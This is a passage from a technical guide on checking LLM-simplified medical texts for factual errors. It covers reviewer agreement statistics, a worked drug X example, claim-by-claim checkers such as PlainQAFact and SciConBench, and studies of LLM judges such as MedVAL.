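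*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If A marked 9% of sentences at random and B marked 7%, both would mark the same sentence with probability 0.09 × 0.07 = 0.006, and both would pass it with probability 0.91 × 0.93 = 0.846. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.853. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (0.92 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) = 0.46

Kappa can be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose the reviewers had again disagreed on eight sentences, but had both marked the same 46 and both passed the other 46. Agreement would still be 92%, but chance agreement would be only 50%, and kappa would be 0.84.

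*Gwet's AC1* uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For a yes-or-no decision, chance agreement is 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of sentences marked. Here *q* is 0.08, chance agreement is 0.147 and AC1 is 0.91. AC1 avoids kappa's low value when errors are rare, but it can be reassuringly high even when reviewers rarely find the same errors.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which gives 0.46 here. It can handle more than two reviewers, missing scores and rating scales, where it can treat 1 against 4 as a larger disagreement than 3 against 4. Krippendorff suggested relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.80. Like kappa, alpha can be low when errors are rare, even if reviewers almost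 always agree. In Ondov and colleagues' contest, over 98% of fluency scores were perfect, yet alpha was −0.03, slightly worse than chance.

No single statistic is enough, so a review should also publish the table of counts. In this example, the reviewers marked 12 sentences between them but agreed on only 4. The counts also give a rough estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. B found 4 of A's 9 errors (44%). If B found the same share of all errors, B's 7 would imply about 16 in total, so both reviewers missed about 4. The real number is probably higher, because errors that are hard for one reviewer to spot are usually hard for the other.

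### How far experts disagree

Chen and colleagues asked four medical experts to compare 246 pairs of AI summaries of patients' questions, medical answers and conversations with doctors. For each pair, the experts chose the better summary or called it a tie. All four agreed in 19.2% of cases, and at least three agreed in 54%. Random choices would have produced about 4% and 33%. The average kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.04 to 0.24 across the five datasets.

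These figures are alarming, but they measure which summaries experts preferred, so they don't show that experts agree on factual errors only a fifth of the time. The instructions asked about coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and two summaries of a short question may differ only in style. Experts agreed most on summaries of fact-based medical answers. Other reviews that asked narrower questions found much more agreement.

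| What reviewers decided | Source | Reviewers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two summaries is better | Chen and colleagues | 4 medical experts | kappa 0.04–0.24 |
| How good a summary is, from 1 to 4 | Han | 8 cardiologists, 2 per summary | alpha 0.69 |
| How well a summary reports each trial result | Joseph and colleagues | 2 medical students | kappa 0.47 |
| How well it describes each PICO part | Joseph and colleagues | 2 medical students | kappa 0.56–0.80 |
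| Whether a sentence is faithful | Ondov and colleagues | science writers | alpha 0.81 |
| Whether an added statement is correct | Joseph and colleagues | 2 medical students | kappa 0.86 |
| Which errors a sentence contains | Salvi and colleagues | 2 physicians | alpha 0.99 |

The rows are only roughly comparable. Joseph and colleagues used a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of options, which usually gives higher values than Cohen's when most scores are the same. Their PICO figures come from 15 summaries, and Ondov and colleagues' comes from three abstracts.

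The 0.99 calls for caution because it is so much higher than the rest. Salvi and colleagues had trained their physicians thoroughly, but agreement that close is unusual for a task with 11 error types. High agreement also doesn't prove that reviewers are right. After the physicians had corrected the summaries, two readers from each intended audience rated a sample of them for faithfulness. The summaries for laypeople scored 5 out of 5, while those for pre-medical students scored 4.34. Either the physicians left some errors in, or the student readers saw errors where there were none.

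Expert disagreement matters most when researchers use experts to test an automatic checker. In Chen and colleagues' study, each expert matched the majority view of the other three only 40–50% of the time, so we shouldn't expect a model to match that majority much more often. The disagreement also makes some results look better than they are. GPT-4's choice matched at least one of the four experts 83% of the time, but the experts split so often that a judge picking at random would have done so at least about 60% of the time.

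The safest standard is a list of specific errors, each with the passage from the source text or medical reference that proves it. A second expert can check the list even if the two experts' preferences differ. Disagreements about severity or usefulness often remain after discussion, and recording both opinions is better than averaging them.

### A completed scoring sheet

In a made-up example, reviewers A and B score "Drug X cuts your risk of stroke by a third and is safe" on the PICO scale, counting each result separately.

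| Item | Source text | Simplified text | A | B | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | adults over 65 | "your" | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Intervention | drug X for two years | "Drug X" | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparator | placebo | not mentioned | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Outcomes | stroke, major bleeding | stroke only | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Stroke result | 2.0% against 3.0%; "may have lowered" | "cuts… by a third" | 3 | 3 | 3 |
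| Bleeding result | 2.5% against 1.5% | "is safe" | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The reviewers gave the same score on only two of the six rows. For the bleeding result, A gave 1 because the summary never mentions bleeding, and B gave 2 because "safe" misrepresents the result. They settled on 2, which shows a flaw in the scale, since a false reassurance gets a better score than an omission. The list of marked errors makes up for this by recording severity.

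| Marked words | Evidence in the source text | Type | Severity | Marked by | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is safe" | more major bleeding on drug X | invented claim | critical | A and B | delete |
| no mention of bleeding | 2.5% against 1.5% | omission | clinically significant | A | add "25 in every 1,000 people on drug X had major bleeding, compared with 15 on a dummy pill" |
| "your" | "adults over 65" | overgeneralisation | clinically significant | A and B | "people over 65" |
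| "cuts" | "may have lowered" | lost qualifier | clinically significant | B | "may lower" |
| "by a third" | 2.0% against 3.0% | no baseline | clinically significant | A | "from 30 to 20 in every 1,000" |
| no comparator | "placebo" | omission | minor | A and B | "compared with a dummy pill" |
| no duration | "two years" | omission | minor | B | "over two years" |

Reviewer A had rated the word "your" as a minor error and reviewer B had rated it as clinically significant, so they kept the higher rating. Both gave the stroke result a 3, but A objected that the baseline was missing and B that the word "may" had been dropped. Either reviewer alone would have missed two of the seven errors.

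The last line of the sheet is for a lay reader's answer. In this example, the reader was asked whether drug X could cause harm and answered, "No, it's safe." After the reviewers correct the text, they should ask the same question of a lay reader who has not seen the first version.

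## Checking a text claim by claim

In the drug X scoring sheet, it took two reviewers to find seven errors in a 13-word sentence. Software can do part of this work by splitting a text into small claims and checking each one against the source text. Simpler automatic scores, which compare the wording of two texts, can't do this.

### Why comparing words is not enough

The oldest scores compare a simplified text with a human-written reference version. BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases the two share, and SARI scores the words the writer kept, added and deleted. Researchers still use all three, for example in *Enhancing Accessibility of Medical Texts through Large Language Model-Driven Plain Language Adaptation* (2026).

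Suppose the reference sentence is "The trial did not show that drug X is safe." The simplest version of ROUGE scores another sentence against it by doubling the number of words they share and dividing by the total number of words in both.

| Simplified sentence | Meaning | Shared words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The trial did show that drug X is safe" | opposite | 9 | 18/19 = 0.95 |
| "This study cannot tell us whether the medicine is harmless" | nearly the same | 2 | 4/20 = 0.20 |

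Swapped numbers are even harder to detect. The sentence "Major bleeding occurred in 1.5% of the drug X group and 2.5% of the placebo group" reverses the two figures, but it contains the same words as the correct sentence, so it scores 1.00. Counting pairs of neighbouring words lowers the score only to 0.87.

BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, then compares those lists, so "medicine" can match "drug". This is fairer to paraphrases than exact matching, but it can miss factual errors. "1.5%" and "2.5%" occur in similar contexts and so tend to get similar lists, and dropping a "not" leaves most of the sentence unchanged.

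Adding more reference versions doesn't solve the problem. Ondov and colleagues had four for every sentence, and word-overlap scores still matched their raters' judgements of accuracy poorly. A hospital simplifying a new scan report has no reference version to compare it with.

### From a text to a list of labelled claims

Claim-by-claim checking needs only the source text and, for added explanations, a medical reference. It has five steps:

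1. Split the simplified text into *atomic claims*, the smallest statements that a checker can judge true or false on their own.
2. Restore any missing context, so that "it is safe" becomes "drug X is safe".
3. Find the evidence for each claim.
4. Label each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
5. Add up the labels.

Applied to "Drug X cuts your risk of stroke by a third and is safe", the first four steps could give this result:

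| Atomic claim | Evidence in the abstract | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X lowers the risk of stroke | "may have lowered" | unsupported, because it is too certain |
| The risk falls by a third | 2.0% against 3.0% | supported |
| The result applies to any reader | "adults over 65" | unsupported, because it is too broad |
| Drug X is safe | more major bleeding on drug X | contradicted |

A claim's label depends on where the checker looks for evidence. In *TripleCheck*, González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek (2025) describe a tool that checks each claim against both the supplied documents and a database of biomedical relationships from papers, patents and trials. They tested it on SciFact, a set of scientific claims that annotators had compared with research abstracts. The database supported about 10% of the claims that annotators had marked as unsupported or contradicted. One was that vitamin B12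 deficiency raises blood levels of homocysteine, which is true but was not in the abstract. Reporting the document and database results separately distinguishes faithfulness to the source from factuality.

### Factual precision and factual recall

*Factual precision* measures whether the stated claims are supported:

precision = supported claims in the simplified text / all claims in the simplified text

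*Factual recall* measures whether the needed facts are present:

recall = needed facts that the simplified text conveys / all needed facts

Suppose a text about drug X needs to include eight facts: the age group, the two-year duration, the comparison with placebo, the lower stroke rate, the two stroke figures, the uncertainty about the benefit, the higher rate of major bleeding, and the two bleeding figures. The table compares four versions of the text. The repaired text restored the qualifiers but left out the bleeding.

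| Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| "Drug X cuts your risk of stroke by a third and is safe" | 1/4 = 25% | 1/8 = 13% |
| Repaired text, no mention of bleeding | 7/7 = 100% | 6/8 = 75% |
| Repaired text with the bleeding figures swapped | 7/9 = 78% | 6/8 = 75% |
| Repaired text with the correct bleeding figures | 9/9 = 100% | 8/8 = 100% |

Precision falls when a text contains invented claims, wrong numbers or overgeneralisations, but a text that omits the bleeding can still have perfect precision. That omission lowers recall, which would not fall if a model added "and is safe" to the complete text.

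Both measures also count every claim equally. The version with swapped figures has a precision of 78%, which sounds acceptable, but it presents the drug's main harm as a benefit. A reviewer should therefore check which claims failed, and how serious each error is, before looking at the score.

Recall also depends on who decides which facts are needed. In *FactEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) treated every sentence of a clinical note as needed and weighted it by the number of facts it contained. Under this rule, a simplified leaflet would score lower for leaving out the notation of a confidence interval.

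In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, by Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, doctors instead chose three facts per patient that a discharge summary must include, such as an appointment the following week to remove a small skin cancer. Ten language models then voted on whether each summary included each fact. Summaries by GPT-4o scored 48% when it wrote them from a single prompt and 65% when it worked through the notes one at a time and then checked its draft. This approach suits patient texts better, but checking three facts can't show whether another important one is missing.

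### Three ways to label a claim

An *entailment model* is a fairly small language model trained on pairs of sentences to predict whether one implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. Its performance depends heavily on which pairs it was trained on. In the SciFact results that González and colleagues cite, an entailment model called PubMedBERT had an F1 score of 0.63 after training on general sentence pairs and 0.79 after further training on medical ones. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

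Some of these tools compare the texts one sentence at a time. SummaC, for example, scores pairs of sentences and then combines the results. The bleeding sentence in the drug X abstract doesn't name the groups, so a model given only that sentence can't determine whether 2.5% refers to drug X.

A *question answering* tool picks a phrase from the simplified text, writes a question that the phrase answers, and then answers the question from the source text. Take the sentence "About 15 in every 1,000 people on drug X had major bleeding." If the tool picks "15 in every 1,000", it asks how many people on drug X had major bleeding. The abstract gives 2.5%, so the answers differ and the tool catches the error. But if it picks "major bleeding", it asks what happened to 15 in every 1,000 people on drug X. The answer from the abstract is probably also "major bleeding", so the tool would miss the error.

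SummaC and the widely used question-answering tool QAFactEval were built for summaries. *Evaluating Document Simplification* (2024) cautions that they may favour very short texts, which contain little to check, and texts that barely change the original.

The third option is to give an LLM the claim and the source text and ask for a label. Munnangi and colleagues found that GPT-4o and similar models judged clinical notes more accurately than older entailment models. An LLM can also read the whole abstract at once, which solves the problem with the bleeding sentence. But *Understanding Faithfulness and Reasoning of Large Language Models on Plain Biomedical Summaries* (Fang, Dai and Karimi, 2024) found that LLMs tended to be overconfident when judging faithfulness, so the prompt and the judge's biases need testing too.

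### PlainQAFact: checking explanations separately

Most of these tools compare everything with the source text, so they tend to mark down a correct definition that the abstract doesn't contain. You and Guo designed PlainQAFact to avoid this. It works in three stages:

1. A small language model sorts each sentence into those that restate the abstract and those that add explanation.
2. For explanations, the tool retrieves relevant passages from medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work.
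3. The tool checks restatements against the abstract alone, and explanations against the abstract and the retrieved passages, by question answering. The final score is an average over all the sentences.

The sorting model classified 77% of its test sentences correctly. It was trained on labels from annotators who often disagreed about which sentences were explanations, so it was unlikely to do much better.

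To test the tool, You and Guo had GPT-4o copy each of the 200 summaries their annotators examined and introduce an error into every sentence, such as changing "59 million" to "64 million" or "has infected" to "hasn't infected". They did the same with 200 summaries from a larger collection called CELLS. For a third test, they used a collection that Fang and colleagues built from summaries by seven LLMs, which contains errors the models made themselves.

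The table gives the chance, in percent, that a checker scores a randomly chosen correct summary above a randomly chosen faulty one. Guessing would give 50.

| Checker | Annotated summaries, errors added | CELLS summaries, errors added | Models' own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 74.1 | 67.6 | 82.5 |
| QAFactEval | 96.4 | 93.5 | 81.6 |
| PlainQAFact | 96.4 | 93.8 | 66.1 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 99.2 | 99.3 | 75.7 |

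PlainQAFact was far better than SummaC at detecting the added errors but no better than QAFactEval. Its advantage should be clearest on explanations. When You and Guo tested only those sentences, it scored 83.3 and QAFactEval scored 79.3, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). In a separate comparison, adding passages retrieved from the textbooks and StatPearls to the abstract raised PlainQAFact's score on explanations from 72.7 to 81.0.

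The test with added errors was easy because every sentence in a faulty summary was wrong. Real simplified texts are more likely to have one wrong sentence among many good ones. On the models' own errors, PlainQAFact's confidence interval was 49 to 82, so it may have done no better than guessing. You and Guo mainly blame unreliable labels, and they show a sentence marked as wrong that matches its source. There were also only 33 faulty summaries. However, the tool did make some of the mistakes itself.

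One summary cut off a range of values so that it ended in "0". PlainQAFact generated a question about the word "physicians" in that sentence but did not check the number. You and Guo acknowledge that the tool often overlooks numbers, which is a serious weakness for texts about doses and risks. It can also flag correct statements. For example, it gave a low score to a correct description of a contraceptive patch as an adhesive square after retrieving a passage about wound dressings.

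GPT-4o was more accurate than PlainQAFact on the added errors, took about 2 seconds per summary instead of 30, and cost around a cent. Its results varied much more between runs, but You and Guo had set its temperature to 1.0, and a lower setting would probably have reduced the variation. PlainQAFact's main remaining advantages are that a hospital can run it on its own computers and that reviewers can see the question and answer behind each score.

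### SciConBench: testing the checker against doctors

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, built a claim-by-claim checker for SciConBench, a collection of more than 9,000 health questions from Cochrane reviews. Models search for evidence and write a conclusion, and the checker compares it with the published review. Because the models write conclusions rather than simplify a given text, their scores are not error rates for patient texts. The checking method is still relevant because doctors tested both how it splits text into claims and how it labels them.

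The pipeline has six steps:

1. Break the text into sentences and discard filler.
2. Split each sentence into atomic claims.
3. Replace vague references, such as "this treatment", with names.
4. Add any missing comparison or condition.
5. Remove claims that are irrelevant to the question.
6. Remove duplicates.

Jung and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to split the text and handle vague references, and the smaller GPT-5 mini for the last three steps. This cut the cost from $0.35 to $0.13 per conclusion. For patient texts, it is probably better to skip the relevance step, because it could remove an invented claim before anyone checks it.

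Two doctors rated 469 claims that the pipeline had extracted from 200 sentences. They judged 96.4% of the claims faithful to their source sentences and 96.0% complete. The claims together captured the full meaning of 98.0% of the sentences, and 90.5% of the sentences had no duplicate claims.

Jung and colleagues calculate precision by multiplying the share of supported claims by one minus the share of contradicted claims. With one of its four claims supported and one contradicted, the original drug X sentence would score 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19. But their labelling guide counts overstatement as contradiction, so three claims would be contradicted and the score would be 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.06. Two checkers could thus find the same faults in the sentence and score it 25% or 6%, depending on whether they use only the share of supported claims or follow Jung and colleagues' formula and guide.

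To test the labelling, two doctors checked 129 claims for precision and 119 facts for recall, spending about six minutes on each. A third doctor settled their disagreements. The LLM judge was GPT-5.4 mini.

| Task | Doctors with each other | Judge with each doctor, on average | Judge with the settled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 69% (kappa 0.52) | 70% (kappa 0.51) | 83% |
| Recall | 83% (kappa 0.66) | 85% (kappa 0.70) | 90% |

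The judge therefore agreed with the doctors about as often as they agreed with each other. The figures are somewhat inflated because Jung and colleagues chose the best model, prompt and settings using the same claims. An accuracy of 83% is also too low to approve a text without review. If errors were independent, a judge with that accuracy would label all nine claims in the full drug X text correctly about 19% of the time. Checking a simplified text against a short abstract should be easier than checking it against a whole review, but nobody has measured by how much.

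One of the judge's common mistakes was rejecting a claim because it used a different medical term from the source, even though the doctors considered the two terms equivalent. Simplification often replaces medical terms, so a judge that makes this mistake could flag many good substitutions.

Jung and colleagues also ran the published conclusions through the checker, and these scored an F1 of 0.95, so even a perfect text would seem to lose a few points to mistakes in splitting and labelling. The best model in the main test scored 0.34 when it could not look up the published review, and GPT-6.1 Sol later reached 0.41.

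### When splitting changes the meaning

The few bad claims extracted by SciConBench's pipeline often lacked a qualifier. One model had written that "some studies" found fewer chemotherapy side effects in people taking melatonin, but the extracted claim stated a general association. Another claim kept the warning that a higher risk of lymphoma could not be excluded but omitted the figures showing how large the risk might be.

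Separating an instruction from its condition can be dangerous in a discharge letter. Suppose a checker splits "Stop drug X if haemoglobin is below 100 g/L" into "Stop drug X" and "Haemoglobin is below 100 g/L". If the simplified letter leaves out the haemoglobin limit, the checker will still match "Stop drug X" to the first claim and label it as supported.

Splitters built for other kinds of text are especially prone to this. FActScore, a popular tool from 2023, was developed on biographies, where a sentence such as "Michael Collins was a pilot" needs no conditions. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) compared it with VeriScore, a more selective tool, and with its own splitter for medical answers. Two annotators examined the claims each tool extracted from the same three answers.

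| Splitter | Claims extracted | Valid claims | Claims that had lost a condition or qualifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 75 | 14 | 17 |
| MedScore | 39 | 28 | 4 |
| VeriScore | 10 | 9 | 0 |

Three answers are a small sample, and the researchers were judging their own tool. VeriScore also looks better here than it is, because it extracted no claims from 44 of the 300 answers in the full set and so couldn't find errors in them.

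The choice of splitter greatly affected the final score. With GPT-4o labelling the claims, the same set of answers scored 32% with FActScore's splitter, 70% with MedScore's and 82% with VeriScore's, though the VeriScore figure leaves out answers from which it extracted no claims. The source of evidence also mattered. MedScore's claims scored 63% against retrieved medical literature and 93% against the doctors' replies on which the answers were based.

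Models also split the same text differently when given the same instructions. Munnangi and colleagues had four models split 2,168 clinical notes, and some produced 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others. More facts did not mean better coverage, as smaller models often left out important details. A hospital comparing two simplification prompts should therefore use the same model to split the text from both and check a sample of the claims by hand.

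One remedy is to split less finely. If a text reads "Drug X causes bleeding because it prevents strokes", a checker could find support for each effect separately and miss the false causal link between them. *MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) groups related claims into short passages that keep a conclusion with its reasons or conditions. Annotators turned 5,755 atomic claims from 276 medical answers into 2,524 passages.

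With GPT-5.4 as the checker, the F1 score for detecting false statements rose from 0.32 on atomic claims to 0.43 on passages, whether people or a model grouped the claims. Weaker checkers benefited less. When GPT-5.4 grouped the claims and Llama 3.3 70B checked them, the score fell from 0.32 to 0.24. This matters for hospitals that can only run models like Llama on patient data.

All these scores are low, partly because the checkers had to judge each statement from memory, without a source text. Annotators also judged 4.9% of the passages differently depending on whether they considered medicine in general or the specific patient. A claim in a discharge letter can therefore be true in general but wrong for the patient, so the checker needs the patient's record as well as the medical literature.

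## Using an LLM as the judge

A claim-by-claim checker can lose the condition attached to a conclusion. An LLM judge can read the original and simplified texts in full, then name, grade and explain each error, which is closer to what an expert reviewer does. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reviewed 134 medical studies that used LLM judges, 46 of them from January and February 2026. The most common judge was GPT-4o, which means much of the evidence concerns old models.

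### What the judge receives and returns

The judge needs the source text, the simplified text and a scoring guide that defines the error types and severity levels. Without written definitions, models may agree little on severity. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two frontier models grade the importance of clinical details, and the models agreed at a kappa of only 0.18. Two other models reached 0.66 with a written guide, though the change of models may explain part of the gain.

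A short prompt for simplified texts could read:

The LLM judge should compare the simplified text with the source text, because patients will read only the simplified text. Working from the source alone, it first lists every fact a patient needs: who was studied, for how long, compared with what, each result and harm with its numbers, how certain each conclusion is, and every instruction with its conditions. It marks each fact as present, partly present or absent in the simplified text. For each claim in the simplified text, it then copies the source passage that supports or contradicts the claim, or writes "no source passage" if there is none, even if the claim seems true. It lists every problem with the suspect words (or "absent"), the source passage, the error type, the severity and a one-sentence reason. The error types are altered or misleading number, lost qualifier, overgeneralisation,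 omission, invented claim, and "explanation to check", which is the label for a helpful definition without a source passage. Plain wording is not an error. A problem is minor if the patient would understand and do the same things, clinically significant if it could change the patient's understanding or actions, and critical if it could lead to serious harm. The verdict is "correct before use" if any problem is clinically significant or critical, and "no serious problem found" otherwise.

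For "Drug X cuts your risk of stroke by a third and is safe", a good answer would include these rows:

| Suspect words | Source passage | Error type | Severity | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is safe" | "Major bleeding occurred in 2.5% and 1.5%" | invented claim | critical | a patient might ignore signs of bleeding |
| absent | "Major bleeding occurred in 2.5% and 1.5%" | omission | clinically significant | the patient can't weigh the harm against the benefit |
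| "your" | "Adults over 65" | overgeneralisation | clinically significant | younger readers would think it applies to them |
| "cuts" | "may have lowered" | lost qualifier | clinically significant | the benefit is uncertain |
| "by a third" | "2.0%" and "3.0%" | misleading number | clinically significant | the reader can't tell how small the benefit is |

The verdict is "correct before use". A reviewer can check each row in seconds because the evidence is beside it, and ordinary software can confirm that the quoted passage occurs in the source. That check is useful because LLM judges sometimes invent flaws or misdescribe the text they are judging, as Li and colleagues report.

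### Why the prompt starts with a list of facts

LLM judges are much worse at noticing missing information than wrong information. Fox and colleagues measured this with 495 pairs of clinical notes they built from recorded or scripted consultations. One note in each pair was verified, and the other was a copy with one fact removed (293 pairs) or one statement added or altered (202 pairs). The judge read the consultation transcript and scored each note separately.

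Eight simple judge designs ranked the faulty copy below the verified note 79–94% of the time when the copy contained an added or altered statement, but only 50–63% of the time when a fact had been removed, where guessing would give 50%. Fox and colleagues attribute this difference to omissions leaving no words for the judge to examine, even when it is asked the open question "is anything missing?"

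Listing the facts first breaks that question into smaller ones, such as "Does the note record the penicillin allergy?" The table shows how often different methods flagged a single note when they did not have the verified version to compare it with.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no question about accuracy and completeness | 40.3% | 31.8% |
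| One score from 0 to 10, averaged over eight runs | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the facts, check each one, flag the note if a critical fact is absent | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists and checks the facts, with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The last two methods are clearly better, but even the best one missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with an omission, though it caught 59% of critical omissions. When the note still stated the fact in full elsewhere, the best method caught 7% of omissions and the fact-by-fact method caught none. Such repetition is common in clinical notes and probably rarer in short patient texts.

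The single prompt depended on the model reasoning before it answered. With reasoning switched off, the same prompt flagged 23% of notes with an omission and 22% of complete ones, so its flags were useless for finding omissions. A hospital that turns reasoning off to save money could lose most of the benefit.

Fox and colleagues chose the flagging rules for both successful methods after seeing some of the results, and the single prompt's threshold didn't work on notes from commercial products until they reset it. Fox also works for Composo, which runs LLM judges. The results still support listing the facts first, but a hospital can't expect the same detection rates on its own texts.

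### One score or many questions

A single score can hide a serious error among many correct facts. In a smaller set of notes, Fox and colleagues combined the judge's verdicts on individual facts in two ways. Averaging them into a coverage score caught 7.6% of notes with an omission. Each consultation had about 38 facts, so one missing fact barely changes the average. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%, with the same rate of false alarms.

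Splitting a judgement into questions also shows what went wrong. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, had a model write 30 questions for checking summaries, in five groups. The last group covers certainty. Here are its six questions in shortened form, as yes-or-no questions about the drug X sentence:

| Does the summary... | Answer | Evidence |
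|---|---|---|
| present a tentative claim as definite? | yes | "may have lowered" became "cuts" |
| add confidence the source doesn't support? | yes | "is safe" |
| give probabilities with the right size and wording? | partly | "a third" is correct but has no baseline |
| drop hedging words? | yes | "may" is gone |
| keep claims tied to the study that made them? | no | it never mentions a trial |
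| turn a preliminary finding into an established fact? | yes | one trial became a general truth |

"Yes" is the good answer to two of these questions and the bad answer to the other four. Anyone counting the answers should first reword the questions so that "yes" means the same thing in all six. Three of the questions also catch the same missing "may", so the number of bad answers can be higher than the number of errors.

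The original questions used a scale from 1 to 10. Sheth and colleagues averaged the scores within each group, then trained a small classifier on English examples with human labels to turn the averages into a verdict. On news summaries in eight other languages, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on faithful texts and on unfaithful texts) was 74.9%, compared with 70.1% for one direct question. On answers to questions in four languages, it was 81.6%, compared with 76.7%.

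Part of that gain came from the human labels. When the model combined its own answers without the classifier, balanced accuracy was 74.3% on the summaries and 77.2% on the question answers, the latter only half a point better than asking directly. Scoring one group of questions at a time instead of all 30 together added one or two points. None of the texts were medical, so the main reason to use these questions in medicine is that they match the errors that simplification causes.

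The certainty questions don't catch omissions, such as the failure to mention the bleeding. A checklist in *Gavel* (2026), a paper on legal summaries, covers some omissions, with items such as whether a text gives the number of participants, the reasons for doubt and the gaps in the evidence.

A judge can also compare the strength of the wording with a formal rating of the evidence. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) uses GRADE, a system that rates certainty from high to very low. High certainty allows a plain statement, moderate calls for "probably" or "likely", low for "may" or "might", and very low for "very uncertain". An answer loses three points if it presents an effect as proven or expresses certainty more than one level too high. The abstract of a single trial rarely contains a GRADE rating, so someone would have to supply it. Otherwise the judge will have to estimate the certainty of the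 evidence as well as the strength of the wording.

### MedVAL: a judge trained on planted errors

MedVAL, from *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025), is the test that comes closest to checking simplified patient texts. Its test set contains 840 texts written by language models, of which 190 are patient-friendly versions of radiology conclusions. The rest are answers about medicines, shortened patient questions, radiology summaries, Spanish translations of hospital notes, and notes of doctor–patient conversations.

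The researchers told the models to include errors at one of four randomly chosen levels of seriousness, from none to dangerous. The models didn't always comply, so the set contains planted errors and natural ones. Twelve physicians then compared the texts with their inputs, without being told about the planted errors. They marked errors in 11 categories:

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Hallucinations | fabricated claim, misleading justification, misidentified detail, false comparison, incorrect recommendation |
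| Omissions | missing claim, missing comparison, missing context |
| Certainty | overstated intensity, understated intensity |
| Other | anything else |

Fabricated claims were the most common error, at 45.7%, followed by missing claims at 14.0%. These percentages partly reflect which errors the models planted, so they don't show how often each error occurs in practice.

The physicians also gave each text a risk level. Expert review is unnecessary at level 1, optional at level 2, and required at level 3, while level 4 texts should be rewritten by an expert. Agreement was high (alpha 0.85) on the 90 texts that several physicians graded.

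The table shows how well judges matched the physicians' four levels, as an F1 score averaged over the levels.

| Judge | All tasks | Simplified radiology conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.545 | 0.587 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.542 | 0.583 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.515 | 0.486 |
| MedGemma 27B, a medical model | 0.482 | 0.451 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.480 | 0.496 |
| Gemma 3 27B, a general model | 0.459 | 0.442 |
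| Qwen3 4B | 0.428 | 0.390 |
| Qwen3 4B after MedVAL training | 0.527 | 0.537 |
| GPT-4o after MedVAL training | 0.587 | 0.605 |

LLM judges did better at separating levels 1 and 2 (safe) from levels 3 and 4 (unsafe). Untrained GPT-4o was right 85% of the time. It missed 16.5% of the unsafe texts and flagged 13.9% of the safe ones.

MedVAL training needs no physician labels. GPT-4o wrote clean and deliberately damaged versions of 2,000 medical texts, then graded the damage without relying on the instruction that had produced it. The researchers trained other models on the examples where the grade matched the intended damage. After training, Qwen3 4B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card, nearly matched GPT-4o without this training.

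This matters for hospitals that can't send patient data to an outside company. Medical knowledge alone helped much less than training to find errors. MedGemma scored only slightly higher than Gemma 3, the general model of the same size, while training to find errors raised the score of the much smaller Qwen3 by 0.10.

Training raised the average F1 for the safe-or-unsafe decision from 66% to 83%, but most of the gain came from models that started out very weak, such as Llama 3.2 3B, which rose from 15% to 81%. For GPT-4o, training cut false alarms from 13.9% to 9.4% but raised the share of unsafe texts it missed from 16.5% to 20.8%, which is probably a bad trade for patient texts.

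Aali and colleagues also report that a trained GPT-4o was no worse than a single physician, within a margin of 0.05 in F1. That comparison used only the 90 texts with several graders, 15 from each task, so it is weak evidence that an LLM judge could replace a physician on simplified reports.

### Two judges of clinical summaries

*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* describes a test of LLM judges on summaries that combine several notes from a patient's record for a clinician. Physicians and the judges scored the summaries with the same guide, PDSQI-9, which covers nine attributes, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation.

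OpenAI's o3-mini reached an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.818 with the physicians (95% confidence interval 0.772 to 0.854). The ICC is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the texts rather than between raters, so 1 would be perfect agreement. The median difference between the model's scores and the physicians' was zero. The judge took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about 10 minutes for physicians, according to the review *Artificial Authority*.

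Models that reason before answering did better than other models, including those trained specially for the task, and better than groups of models that discussed their scores. Worked examples in the prompt made GPT-4o a worse judge, so a hospital should test any examples before adding them.

An ICC of 0.818 is strong agreement on quality scores, but it doesn't show that the judge found the same errors as the physicians. Both can give a summary similar scores even if only the physicians notice a wrong dose. The readers were clinicians, so the study also didn't test whether a judge can tell a fair paraphrase for patients from a distortion.

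Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), a Moscow team, had more trouble with the judges they set up in *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*. The judges scored Russian summaries that prepare radiologists to read abdominal CT scans. "Fine-tuning" here means adjusting the prompts and rating scales, not retraining a model. Six models each summarised the records of 30 patients, producing 180 summaries. Groups of three radiologists agreed on scores for each summary, and six judge models of 21 to 33 billion parameters scored the same summaries.

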